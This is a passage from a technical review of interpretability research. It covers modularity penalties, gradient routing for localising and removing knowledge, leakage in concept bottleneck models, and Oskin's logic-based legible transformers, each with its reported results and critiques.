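This hope conflates two properties. A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside them and few or weak connections between them. It has functional modularity if the groups do different things. Researchers can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, but to measure functional modularity they have to run the network and usually disable parts of it. If one group recognises faces and another recognises cars, disabling the face group should impair only face recognition, and disabling the car group only car recognition. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

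A network can satisfy the penalty without separating functions into different groups. Two groups may learn the same function, or a few remaining links may carry everything that one group needs from the other.

### Pricing the connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. For a division of the neurons into groups X₁ to X_k, they calculated the normalised cut,

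n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections leaving group i, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strengths of all the connections of each neuron in the group. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a boundary between groups.

Gradient descent can't minimise the n-cut directly, because assigning neurons to groups is a discrete choice with no gradient. Filan and colleagues instead penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A contains the connection strengths between neurons and D has each neuron's total connection strength on its diagonal. These eigenvalues are close to zero when the graph nearly separates into two, three or four groups, respectively.

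The penalty was tested on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with ten networks per condition. The "shuffled" column gives results after the weights within each layer were randomly rearranged, which keeps their sizes but destroys their original arrangement.

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut with 12 groups | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
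| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy. But shuffling the weights of the penalised networks lowered it further, so the weights were on average arranged less modularly than chance, and the improvement came from their sizes. Part of this may be because the penalty was set for two to four groups, while the n-cut was measured with twelve. With pruning, the arrangement became more modular than chance in seven of the ten networks, but accuracy fell by almost 4 points, and about 46 per cent of the connection strength still crossed between groups.

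It's also unclear which groups of units to look for. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, by Lange and colleagues, grouped units either by how they relate to the input (upstream information) or by how they relate to the output (downstream information). The two approaches agreed little on which units belonged together.

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, charges for the length of connections instead. It gives every neuron a position and minimises

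prediction error + λ Σ d·|w|, with d = A·|x − x′| + y,

where w is a weight, x and x′ are the positions of the two neurons within their layers, and y is the distance between layers. If A is zero, this is an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. At regular intervals the method also swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, whenever that shortens the connections. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

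How much performance fell depended on the task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. On three formula-fitting tasks, the error grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, although it stayed small in absolute terms.

When a task had independent parts, the network split into a separate module for each. For example, a network trained to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, formed two unconnected modules, one for each formula.

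The result was different for addition modulo 59, where the sum wraps round to zero at 59. The trained network had three visible modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, so no two modules could do the task reliably. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to a majority vote that corrects errors, but a vote among three should usually still give the right answer after losing one voter. The large drops suggest that each module supplied evidence the other two lacked, and that a person would have to study all three together to explain any answer.

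### Two modules and a few links

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) is the most careful test of whether structure determines function. Béna and Goodman fixed the connections directly instead of using a penalty, so they knew exactly how modular each network was.

The main network has two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, each fully connected internally. Each module sees an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the digits, and which one depends on whether the two have the same parity (both odd or both even). The task seems ideal for dividing the work cleanly between the modules, because each could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit for its parity.

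Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the possible links between the modules that exist. Their measure of structural modularity is Q, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For two modules it comes to

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

with a maximum of 0.5. In a network of this size, the formula gives these values:

| Links in each direction, out of 625 | p | Q |
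|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 0 |
| 69 | 11% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |

They measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing.** A separate network tries to identify each digit from the state of one module.
- **Ablation.** A separate network learns to identify both digits from both modules, and the researchers then blank out one module and record which digit suffers.
- **Correlation.** They hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and check how similar a module's states remain.

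Each measure gives a value M(m, k) for how closely module m is tied to digit k, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The specialisation score is

½ |[M(0,0) − M(0,1)] − [M(1,0) − M(1,1)]|.

The score is 1 if each module is tied only to its own digit and 0 if both modules are tied equally to both digits. The ideal one-bit solution would score about 0.89 on probing, because knowing whether the other digit is odd or even narrows it to five possibilities, which lets a probe guess it correctly 20 per cent of the time instead of 10.

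On all three measures, specialisation was weak even in networks with Q above 0.4, which researchers would normally call very modular, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The title of an earlier version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), sums up the finding.

#### Why a few links are enough

Q makes the networks look more separate than they are. Reducing the links from 69 to one changes Q by less than 0.1 but removes nearly all the capacity for communication.

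A single link can carry much more than the one bit the task requires. Identifying a digit takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). Because a link transmits a continuous number at every time step, ten distinguishable levels on one link could in principle identify the digit. Training may not find such a fine code, but 69 links can convey the digit without one. The constraint limits the number of links but leaves their strength unrestricted.

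The loss does not reward a module for sending only the parity. If extra detail about the other digit reduces errors even slightly, training will favour sending it, and accuracy did rise with the number of links. The modules can then share the work of recognition through the links, and each holds information about both digits.

The timing of communication also matters. In networks with many links, specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to exchange signals. It then stayed level for clean images but kept falling for noisy ones as new information arrived. A researcher would conclude that a module dealt with one digit if they examined it before the exchange, and with both if they examined it afterwards.

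Limited resources did more to separate the functions than modular wiring alone. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised only when each was too small to recognise both digits. They didn't specialise when the two digits were usually the same, because one could then usually be inferred from the other. When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions and so needed information about both digits.

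Béna and Goodman note that such small networks may be too simple for stronger specialisation to appear. But ample capacity and heavy overlap between tasks both reduced specialisation in these experiments, and a large language model has both.

### Modules tested by intervention

#### Agents that move on a grid

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a connection-length penalty to agents trained by trial and error to move around small grids. They changed the penalty to λ Σ log((d − d_s)|w| + 1), where d_s adjusts how much length counts. The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for one strong connection than for two connections of half the strength. If the distance factor (d − d_s) is 1, a single weight of 1 adds 0.69 to the sum and two weights of ½ together add 0.81, whereas an L1 penalty would be the same for both.

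As the modularity penalty grew, the networks divided into one module per axis of movement. For example, one module read horizontal coordinates and controlled the left and right moves. Soligo and colleagues checked these roles by altering the modules' weights and then running the agents, so the evidence comes from the agents' behavior as well as the pattern of connections.

The average success rate fell moderately. In a task where the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, however strong the penalty was. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the modules became fully independent at high penalties, but the networks also came to rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. Whether an obstacle is in the way depends on its horizontal and vertical coordinates together, and two independent modules can't combine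 them. Some of the separation may therefore have come from losing the ability to avoid obstacles rather than from dividing functions between the modules.

#### Language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler penalty. They assigned neurons to equal groups in advance and measured

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights),

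then minimised the prediction error minus λC. With k groups, random weights give a C of about 1/k. An ordinary image classifier reached only 0.6 for the best two groups their algorithm found, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. With the penalty, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while every part of it became completely clustered.

They tested function by running a network with only one group active, to see whether that group was sufficient for a prediction, or with only that group switched off, to see whether it was necessary. In an image classifier, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. In a version of GPT-2 Small with four groups in its MLP layers, one or two groups were enough for most predictions. In an ordinary fine-tuned copy, a large share of predictions needed three or four. In the first version of the paper, from February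 2025, they took this as evidence that the groups had specialised.

Golechha and colleagues withdraw that conclusion in their revised abstract. After also studying Pythia and Gemma models, they report that clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits".

The original GPT-2 result was weak evidence of specialisation. The four groups would pass the test of sufficiency even if they had all learned the same function, because any one of them would then be enough for a prediction. The penalty covered only the MLP matrices, so attention could still carry information between groups.

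The circuits are smaller partly because a matrix divided into four unconnected groups keeps only a quarter of its weights, much as in models with sparse weights. The same caution applies to a result from a digit classifier trained with the connection-length penalty. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) found that automated searches of this classifier were faster and gave sparser circuits.

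#### Modules that are not groups of neurons

All these tests assume that a module is a set of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) instead looked for functions in separate subspaces, which are sets of directions across a whole population of neurons. For example, if function A depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and function B on their difference, switching off either neuron damages both functions, but removing only the sum damages just A.

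The researchers trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks with no modularity penalty and compared two unrelated tasks. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. For each task, they searched for a part of the network's activity that was sufficient to perform it. They then removed each part in turn and measured the damage to both tasks. Their index rises when removing a part harms the task it was found for and falls when it harms the other task.

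| How the search could define a module | Network with softplus neurons | Network with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A set of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by any bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

(Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1.) The tanh network had no modules when judged by its neurons, because every removal did too much damage to other functions. A more thorough search for the best assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. After a rotation, the same network showed a clear double dissociation.

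The extra freedom of the search tends to raise the index, as with Leavitt and Morcos's rotations, but Saha and colleagues limited this problem by testing the removals on new data. Their evidence for vision and language models is weaker because, for those models, they checked which images or sentences lay close together in each subspace instead of measuring what the model could no longer do.

These results make the negative ones harder to interpret, because Golechha and colleagues' groups could have failed to specialise even if the functions were separable along other directions. Penalties on connections between neurons may also penalise the wrong thing, since two functions can be separable even when every neuron takes part in both.

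### Choosing what each kind of data may change

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the experimenter decides which parameters may learn from which data. Unlike modularity penalties, it leaves the connections alone.

Training works backwards from the error, calculating how much each activation v contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies each step of that calculation by a mask α:

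∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v.

L is the loss, the sum covers every value u that the network calculates directly from v, and the tildes mark the masked gradients. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, no learning signal passes between u and v. The mask can differ for every example and doesn't affect the prediction itself. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the mask for texts about viruses is (1, 0). Both neurons help to predict the text, but the error changes only the weights leading into neuron 1.

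In a first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of the 32 numbers and 5–9 to the second, and added an L1 penalty. They then trained a new decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. It rebuilt 5–9 well but produced almost the same image for every 0–4, which shows that the second half held little information about those digits. The test is strict because the new decoder could have learned to use any information that remained. Without routing, a network trained on only one set of digits learns an encoding that also works well for the other set.

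#### Absorption

In practice, nobody can label all the data on a subject, but Cloud and colleagues found that routing some of it often moves the rest as well. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the learning signal for the word "California" to a single channel of the residual stream. After training, that channel was also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose learning signals they had not routed.

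They call this absorption. In their explanation, training on the labelled data builds useful features in the chosen region, and those features are also active on related unlabelled data. The features reduce the error on that data, so other parts of the network have little left to learn, as in Kleinman and colleagues' two-path networks.

A comparison method that used separate MLP layers for labelled and unlabelled texts supports this explanation. The layers trained on labelled texts were not used to predict unlabelled ones, so no absorption occurred. Deleting the layers trained on labelled texts removed the target knowledge only when every target text was labelled.

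Routing doesn't keep other functions out of the chosen region. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight MLP layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons evidently served general functions too. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two biology examples, the loss remained 0.18 higher on biology and only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The gap was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the comparison, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

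#### How much leaks into other parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, revised the method to prevent this sharing and to measure what escapes. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target knowledge, and treat the training data in three ways:

| Data | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
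| Labelled as target | Active | Reserved only |
| Labelled as other | Set to zero | All others |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the network should still work, because it has been trained to run without them. They also mask the gradients of the parameters themselves. Masking activations, as Cloud and colleagues did, still lets target data change the weights that carry a neuron's output back to the residual stream.

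Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, and left part of the Spanish text unlabelled.

Leakage here means target knowledge that ends up outside the reserved parameters. To measure it, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found how much Spanish gave the same loss on Spanish as the routed model had after deletion. They then divided that amount by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the routed model's training data. With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but performed like an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.007. A model trained on filtered data has a leakage of 1 by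 definition, because it learns normally from every Spanish text the filter misses.

Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes.

The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign very low probabilities to all Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some information about how they fit together. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not in the leakage measurements.

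Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each set of parameters relative to the set's size. Spanish text produced much larger changes than English in the reserved parameters. In the other parameters, Spanish produced only slightly smaller changes than English, although absorption should have made the Spanish changes small. They suggest that the direction of the changes, which they did not measure, may matter more than the size.

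The aim of a more realistic test was to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using imperfect labels from an automatic classifier. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the routed model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. Routing made training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

They then retrained the models on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned. A model given a standard unlearning treatment after training recovered in 50 steps. The routed model needed 350, the same as a model trained without biology or any closely related subject. This suggests that the knowledge was mostly gone rather than hidden in the remaining parameters. Part of the delay, though, occurred because the routed model was slightly worse in general. In the later stages, it relearned at a similar pace to an equally capable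 model trained without the biology articles.

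## What passes through an unconstrained path beside a readable one?

Gradient routing controls where a network stores knowledge, but it doesn't make that knowledge readable. A concept bottleneck model, in the form Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, must first predict a list of concepts that people have named, and then predict the answer from that list alone.

The usual example is bird recognition. The CUB dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 112 concepts such as black wings or a multi-coloured breast. An encoder network estimates the probability of each concept from the photograph. A second step, the head, turns those probabilities into a score for every species. If the head is linear, with a weight W[y,j] from concept j to species y, the concept moves that species' score by

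W[y,j] · (pⱼ − p̄ⱼ),

where pⱼ is the concept's probability for this photograph and p̄ⱼ is its average over the training photographs. In an example from Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the model recognises a rose-breasted grosbeak mainly because its belly and breast are not solid in pattern and its breast has several colours. A person who sees a wrong concept can correct it, and the prediction changes accordingly. Correcting five concepts per photograph raised the accuracy of Park's model from 72 to 97 per cent.

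Such an explanation is complete only if all the information the head receives about the photograph comes from the meaning of the concepts. Other information can reach the head through the exact values of the concept scores, or through a side channel, an unconstrained path that engineers add beside the concepts to recover accuracy.

### Hidden information in the concept scores

Suppose two species both have black wings, and the encoder scores "black wings" at 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other. A reader would correctly conclude from either score that the bird has black wings, but the head can also use the difference between the scores to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. Training encourages it because encoding the species in the scores lowers the error on the species without making any concept wrong.

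Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a score reveals about the answer than the true concept does. For a true concept cᵢ, its learned score ĉᵢ and the answer y, their concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. If the two black-winged species are equally common, the true concept carries 0 bits about the species, the score carries 1 bit, and H(y) is 1 bit. The leakage is then 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, asks whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do. A network can use that extra information as a fallback when it predicts one of the concepts badly.

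Accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage. On a synthetic dataset of three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The models differed only in the weight training gave to concept errors, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. When the true concepts replaced each model's concept scores, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second scored 67 percentage points below a head trained on the true concepts. The second model's head had learned to use information in the concept scores that the true concepts don't contain.

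Across models trained on the bird photographs, CTL had a correlation of 0.72 with this kind of loss, compared with 0.44 for an older leakage score. On images of skin lesions, the correlation was only 0.49. The measures also cover only one concept or one pair at a time, so they could miss a code that exists only in the combination of several scores, as in the earlier example of three neurons whose message can be read only from two of them together.

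Besides making explanations incomplete, leakage can make corrections dangerous. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts describes this, so the model may encode its estimate of spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden estimate.

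Penalising concept errors more heavily reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and models with a penalty weight above about 10 often learned the main task badly. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in models with a hard bottleneck. Engineers train the encoder and head of these models separately and round every score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it, so 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1.

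### Training on shuffled concepts

Park tests for leakage by giving each training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image while keeping its correct answer. The labels keep their overall statistics, so a black crown still tends to come with a black throat, but they give no information about the image they are assigned to. A model that uses only the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing.

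Park ran this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 892 concepts. Guessing gives 1 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy with true concepts | Accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Park's model (hard, with related concepts linked) | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 64.8% | 65.3% |

A fourth design, which models the links between concepts in a different way, scored 5 per cent with shuffled concepts.

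The label-free model gets its concept list from a language model and its concept labels from CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches an image. It was just as accurate when those labels were meaningless. The concept layer calculates 892 continuous numbers from a detailed internal description of the image and passes them to the head. These numbers evidently retain enough information for the head to identify the object. The method also standardises each number before it reaches the head, which can enlarge faint variations much as LayerNorm did in the SoLU models.

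The result shows how much information the concept layer can carry, which may be more than it carries in normal use. Park also had to disable a filter in the label-free method that would have rejected every shuffled concept. But a separate check on the normally trained model supports the same conclusion. Setting 50 concepts to their true values lowered that model's accuracy from 64.8 to 61.2 per cent, while the hard bottleneck's accuracy rose from 62.0 to 64.0. Part of the fall may come from the replacement values, because a continuous activation has no obvious "true" setting.

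### A path around the concepts

Hard bottlenecks lose accuracy when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if the list omits "scales". Engineers therefore often add a side channel, a group of unlabelled units that carry information from the image straight to the head.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on this path by comparing its predictions in the default mode with those in a bottleneck mode. In the bottleneck mode, the side channel has the same value for every input, so only the concepts can affect the prediction. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same answer. They rounded the concept scores in these experiments, which closes the other route for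 hidden information.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. One such task was adding two handwritten digits, with concepts that name the digits. As in the earlier two-path example without penalties, nothing in the loss favoured the readable path.

Debot and Marra therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two modes' predictions. On photographs of faces, this moved work from the unconstrained path back to the readable one with almost no loss of accuracy. Their most accurate models with a linear head scored 84.94 per cent without the penalty and 84.75 per cent with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for judging whether a person was young came from unlabelled units, whereas with it the largest came from concepts such as grey hair.

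That was impossible in some other cases because the head was too simple. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the yes cases from the no cases. A side channel can solve the problem by supplying two more units, one for "first without second" and one for "second without first", which the head adds together. The side channel then contains no information that the concepts lack, but it does a calculation that the readable head can't do. On digit addition, using a linear head made the head easier to read but moved more of the computation into the unreadable side channel. Models with linear heads were either accurate because of the side channel or readable and very inaccurate.

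The side channel can be active despite a high independence score. If the concepts and the side channel each support the same answer strongly enough, setting the side channel to a fixed value leaves the answer unchanged. As with ablation, the total effect can be small even when the direct effect is large.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will often be too inaccurate to use. The useful question is whether the extra information damages what people want from the concepts.

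The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had no leakage, and the other had 500 free units beside its concepts.

| | No leakage | 500 free units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept quality (0.5 is chance) | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Top five weights shared with the leak-free model, per species | 4.45 (another seed) | 4.31 |

Trained in the usual way, the model with free units hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this with an extra term in the loss, which is the error on the species after the true concepts have replaced the predicted ones:

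L_int = average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g produces the concepts and free units from the photograph x, C := c sets the concepts to their true values, and f is the head. This step supplies the true concepts, so the easiest solution is to use them and keep the free units for what the concepts leave out. With this term, the model became more accurate as people corrected its concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the leak-free model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

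Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in a known place where a correction can change it. The biopsy model fails the second condition, because its hidden guess about spread is mixed into the score for tumour grade. The weights in the table are evidence that the bird model's head used the concepts much as a leak-free head does. Without the extra loss term, only 2.0 of the top five weights matched.

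The defence also argues, fairly, that if the concepts are incomplete, a leak-free model explains its prediction with the same partial description of the bird as a leaky one, and gets the species wrong more often. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make a model unresponsive to corrections and may help it exploit misleading correlations, but treats the second problem as common to neural networks in general.

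This argument is good for someone who wants an accurate model and a way to correct it, but weaker for someone who wants to know what else influenced the answer. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections even when much of the information it uses passes through the side channel. Parisini and colleagues found that among concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, those with more leakage could respond better to corrections.

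Comparing the weights doesn't show how much the model relies on its free units either. A free unit with large activations can have a strong effect through a small weight, by the same rescaling that lets networks avoid an L1 penalty. Five hundred small weights can also add up to more than five large ones. The gap in accuracy is more informative, because it suggests that the model needed its free units to get the species right in at least a quarter of the photographs, so the concepts alone wouldn't explain those answers.

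People may not need the leak if they can supply more concepts. Park's hard model reached 72.4 per cent on the same dataset with all 112 concepts, although the comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models differently.

### Language models made of logical units

Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, restricts the form of a language model's units and lets training determine what they detect. This avoids labelling every concept the model might need, which would be an enormous task.

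The design begins with the MLP layers, which Oskin (2026) describes in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*. Each logical unit calculates two numbers between 0 and 1 from its input x,

A = σ(W_a x) and B = σ(W_b x),

and outputs either A·B, meaning "A and B", or A·(1 − B), meaning "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. Other units, called quantifiers, keep a fading record of whether a feature occurred earlier in the text. The record typically halves about every 1.5 tokens. Some of these units respond to a comparative such as "faster" and help to predict "than". The matrix that carries the units' outputs back to the residual stream has no constraint.

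When every MLP unit was logical, training broke down within about 16,000 steps, so Oskin kept some ordinary units in each layer to stabilise it. In the models that combined readable MLPs with readable attention, ordinary units made up 50 or 75 per cent of the MLP units, which left a large unconstrained path beside the readable one.

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) treats attention similarly. The queries, keys and output projection are unchanged, but the values become logical combinations of numbers between 0 and 1. Oskin first tried constraining what a head writes by tying its output to the vocabulary, but this failed because the head's values stopped depending on the text.

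Two penalties encourage the bounded numbers v to behave like clear detectors. A sparsity penalty (L1) pushes them towards 0, and a crispness penalty, the sum of v(1 − v), pushes them towards 0 or 1. Oskin calls a value channel "constant" if its variance across tokens is below 0.003, and "selective" if its variance is higher and its value is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on most tokens.

#### What happened to shallow attention

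Oskin first trained models with readable attention and ordinary MLP layers, then models in which both were readable:

| Model | Selective attention channels | Constant attention channels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLPs, sparsity penalty | 60% | 27% |
| Ordinary MLPs, crispness penalty | 56% | 32% |
| Ordinary MLPs, both penalties | 54% | 37% |
| Partly logical MLPs | 30–35% | 64–69% |

Nearly all the selective channels in the combined models were in deep layers. The selective share was close to zero in the shallow layers and peaked at 87 to 88 per cent in layers 8 and 9 of 12. Oskin interprets this as a division of labour, in which the readable MLPs take over local work in the shallow layers and attention becomes useful mainly in the deep ones.

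A truly constant value channel can't move information between tokens. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so averaging a constant gives the same number whichever tokens the head attends to. An MLP normally couldn't move that information instead, because its input comes from only one position. But Oskin's quantifiers can carry information from recent tokens, so they could plausibly replace some short-range attention. Training the same model without quantifiers would test this.

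Oskin did not switch off the MLPs or trace any function from attention to them, and left the cause to future work. In the combined models with the crispness penalty, only 11 to 25 per cent of the inputs to the logical MLP units were selective, and about 70 per cent were constant. It is therefore unclear how much shallow work those units did.

Some of the "constant" channels may also carry weak signals. Oskin argues that limiting values to between 0 and 1 prevents the rescaling escape, because a sigmoid reaches 0 only if its input goes to minus infinity. But finite inputs can bring it close to 0. Inputs of −5 and −4 give values of 0.007 and 0.018, and a channel that alternates between them would count as constant. The unconstrained output projection could still use that difference. With weights about 20 times larger, it would have the same effect as the difference between the sigmoid's values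 at inputs of 0 and 1.

The crispness penalty is another possible cause. A later paper, Oskin (2026), *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gives the identity

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the channel's average value. The penalty is 0 for a detector that switches cleanly between 0 and 1, but it is also 0 for a channel permanently stuck at either end. Training can therefore satisfy it by producing dead channels. This can't be the whole explanation, since attention trained under the same penalty with ordinary MLPs had far fewer constant channels, but the penalty may do more damage once the MLPs are also logical.

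When Oskin added a penalty for too little variance, 50 per cent of the attention channels were selective even with readable MLPs. Readable MLPs evidently don't force most attention channels to become constant. But variance is also part of the definition of a selective channel, so the penalty directly rewarded a better score. Some channels may vary without doing anything useful.

All the results for combined models in *Legible-by-Construction* come from 125-million-parameter models trained with a single seed, which is a serious limitation at this size. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight ordinary models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. The three that trained badly all scored higher than the others on a measure of how well a unit's weights reveal what activates it, so a model can look more readable because it has learned less.

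The combined models performed about as well as an ordinary model after one pass through the data. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they scored 24.7 and 26.1 per cent with the crispness penalty, and the ordinary model scored 25.4 per cent. After a second pass, the ordinary model was slightly ahead at 27.5 per cent, compared with 26.4 and 26.2.

#### Three overloaded heads

A failed run gives more direct evidence that work can shift onto unconstrained parts. Each layer had nine attention heads with bounded values and three ordinary heads. The model improved for about 16,000 steps and then steadily worsened until Oskin's software stopped the run.

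At that point, between 68 and 99 per cent of the bounded channels in layers 2 to 4 were stuck near 0 or 1. In layers 2 and 3, the ordinary heads wrote vectors 100 to 200 times as large as those from the bounded heads. Oskin's explanation is that the three ordinary heads had to represent whatever the other nine couldn't. As their output grew, it pushed more bounded channels to their limits, which left the ordinary heads with still more to represent. Models with six ordinary heads, or none, trained normally.

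Oskin's measurements show that the few unconstrained heads produced most of the attention output in those layers. The measurements date from about 14,000 steps after the trouble began, so they can't show whether the bounded heads froze first or the ordinary heads grew first.

#### Reading one prediction

Oskin gave a combined model the text "It was the best of times, it was the", and the model predicted "worst" with a probability of 0.83. Oskin split the logit for "worst" into direct contributions from every head and MLP unit, and attributed about three quarters of it to readable parts. The largest contribution came from a logical unit in layer 11 that promotes superlatives such as "greatest" and "best". Another unit, in layer 8, promotes negative words such as "not" and "less".

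The three-quarters estimate is probably too high. It counts all attention heads as readable, including shallow ones whose values are nearly constant. It also counts only direct contributions, so if an ordinary unit in layer 5 supplies the information that makes the superlative unit fire, the whole effect is attributed to the superlative unit.

The share also depends on how we count contributions that cancel. Suppose the readable parts add 8 to the logit and subtract 5, while the ordinary units add 11 and subtract 10. The readable parts then supply 3 of the net 4, or 75 per cent, but only 13 of the 34 points added or subtracted, or 38 per cent. Cancellation on this scale is normal. Across 18 models in *Through the Looking Glass*, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times the net contribution in its favour.

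Knowing what operation a unit performs doesn't necessarily explain the unit, either. The superlative unit computes "A and not B", where A and B both respond to determiners (words such as "the" and "my"). Oskin doesn't claim to understand why that combination should promote superlatives.

#### Removing the reserved units

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* also removes the fixed share of ordinary MLP units. Each unit learns how much to behave as an ordinary unit and how much as a logical one. No unit ended up purely ordinary, and 78 per cent of the inputs to the logical operations were selective. Oskin estimates that 87 per cent of the computation that matters to the output passed through crisp logical operations.

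This is a large improvement on the earlier models, but the unconstrained path remains. By the same estimate, 13 per cent of the important computation still went through something other than crisp logic. In the earlier models, a reader could identify the ordinary units and examine them separately. Now a single unit can mix ordinary and logical calculations, even when it is mostly ordinary, so a reader needs the learned mixture as well as the unit's label to separate them.

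## How could an audit of the constrained parts miss relevant behaviour?

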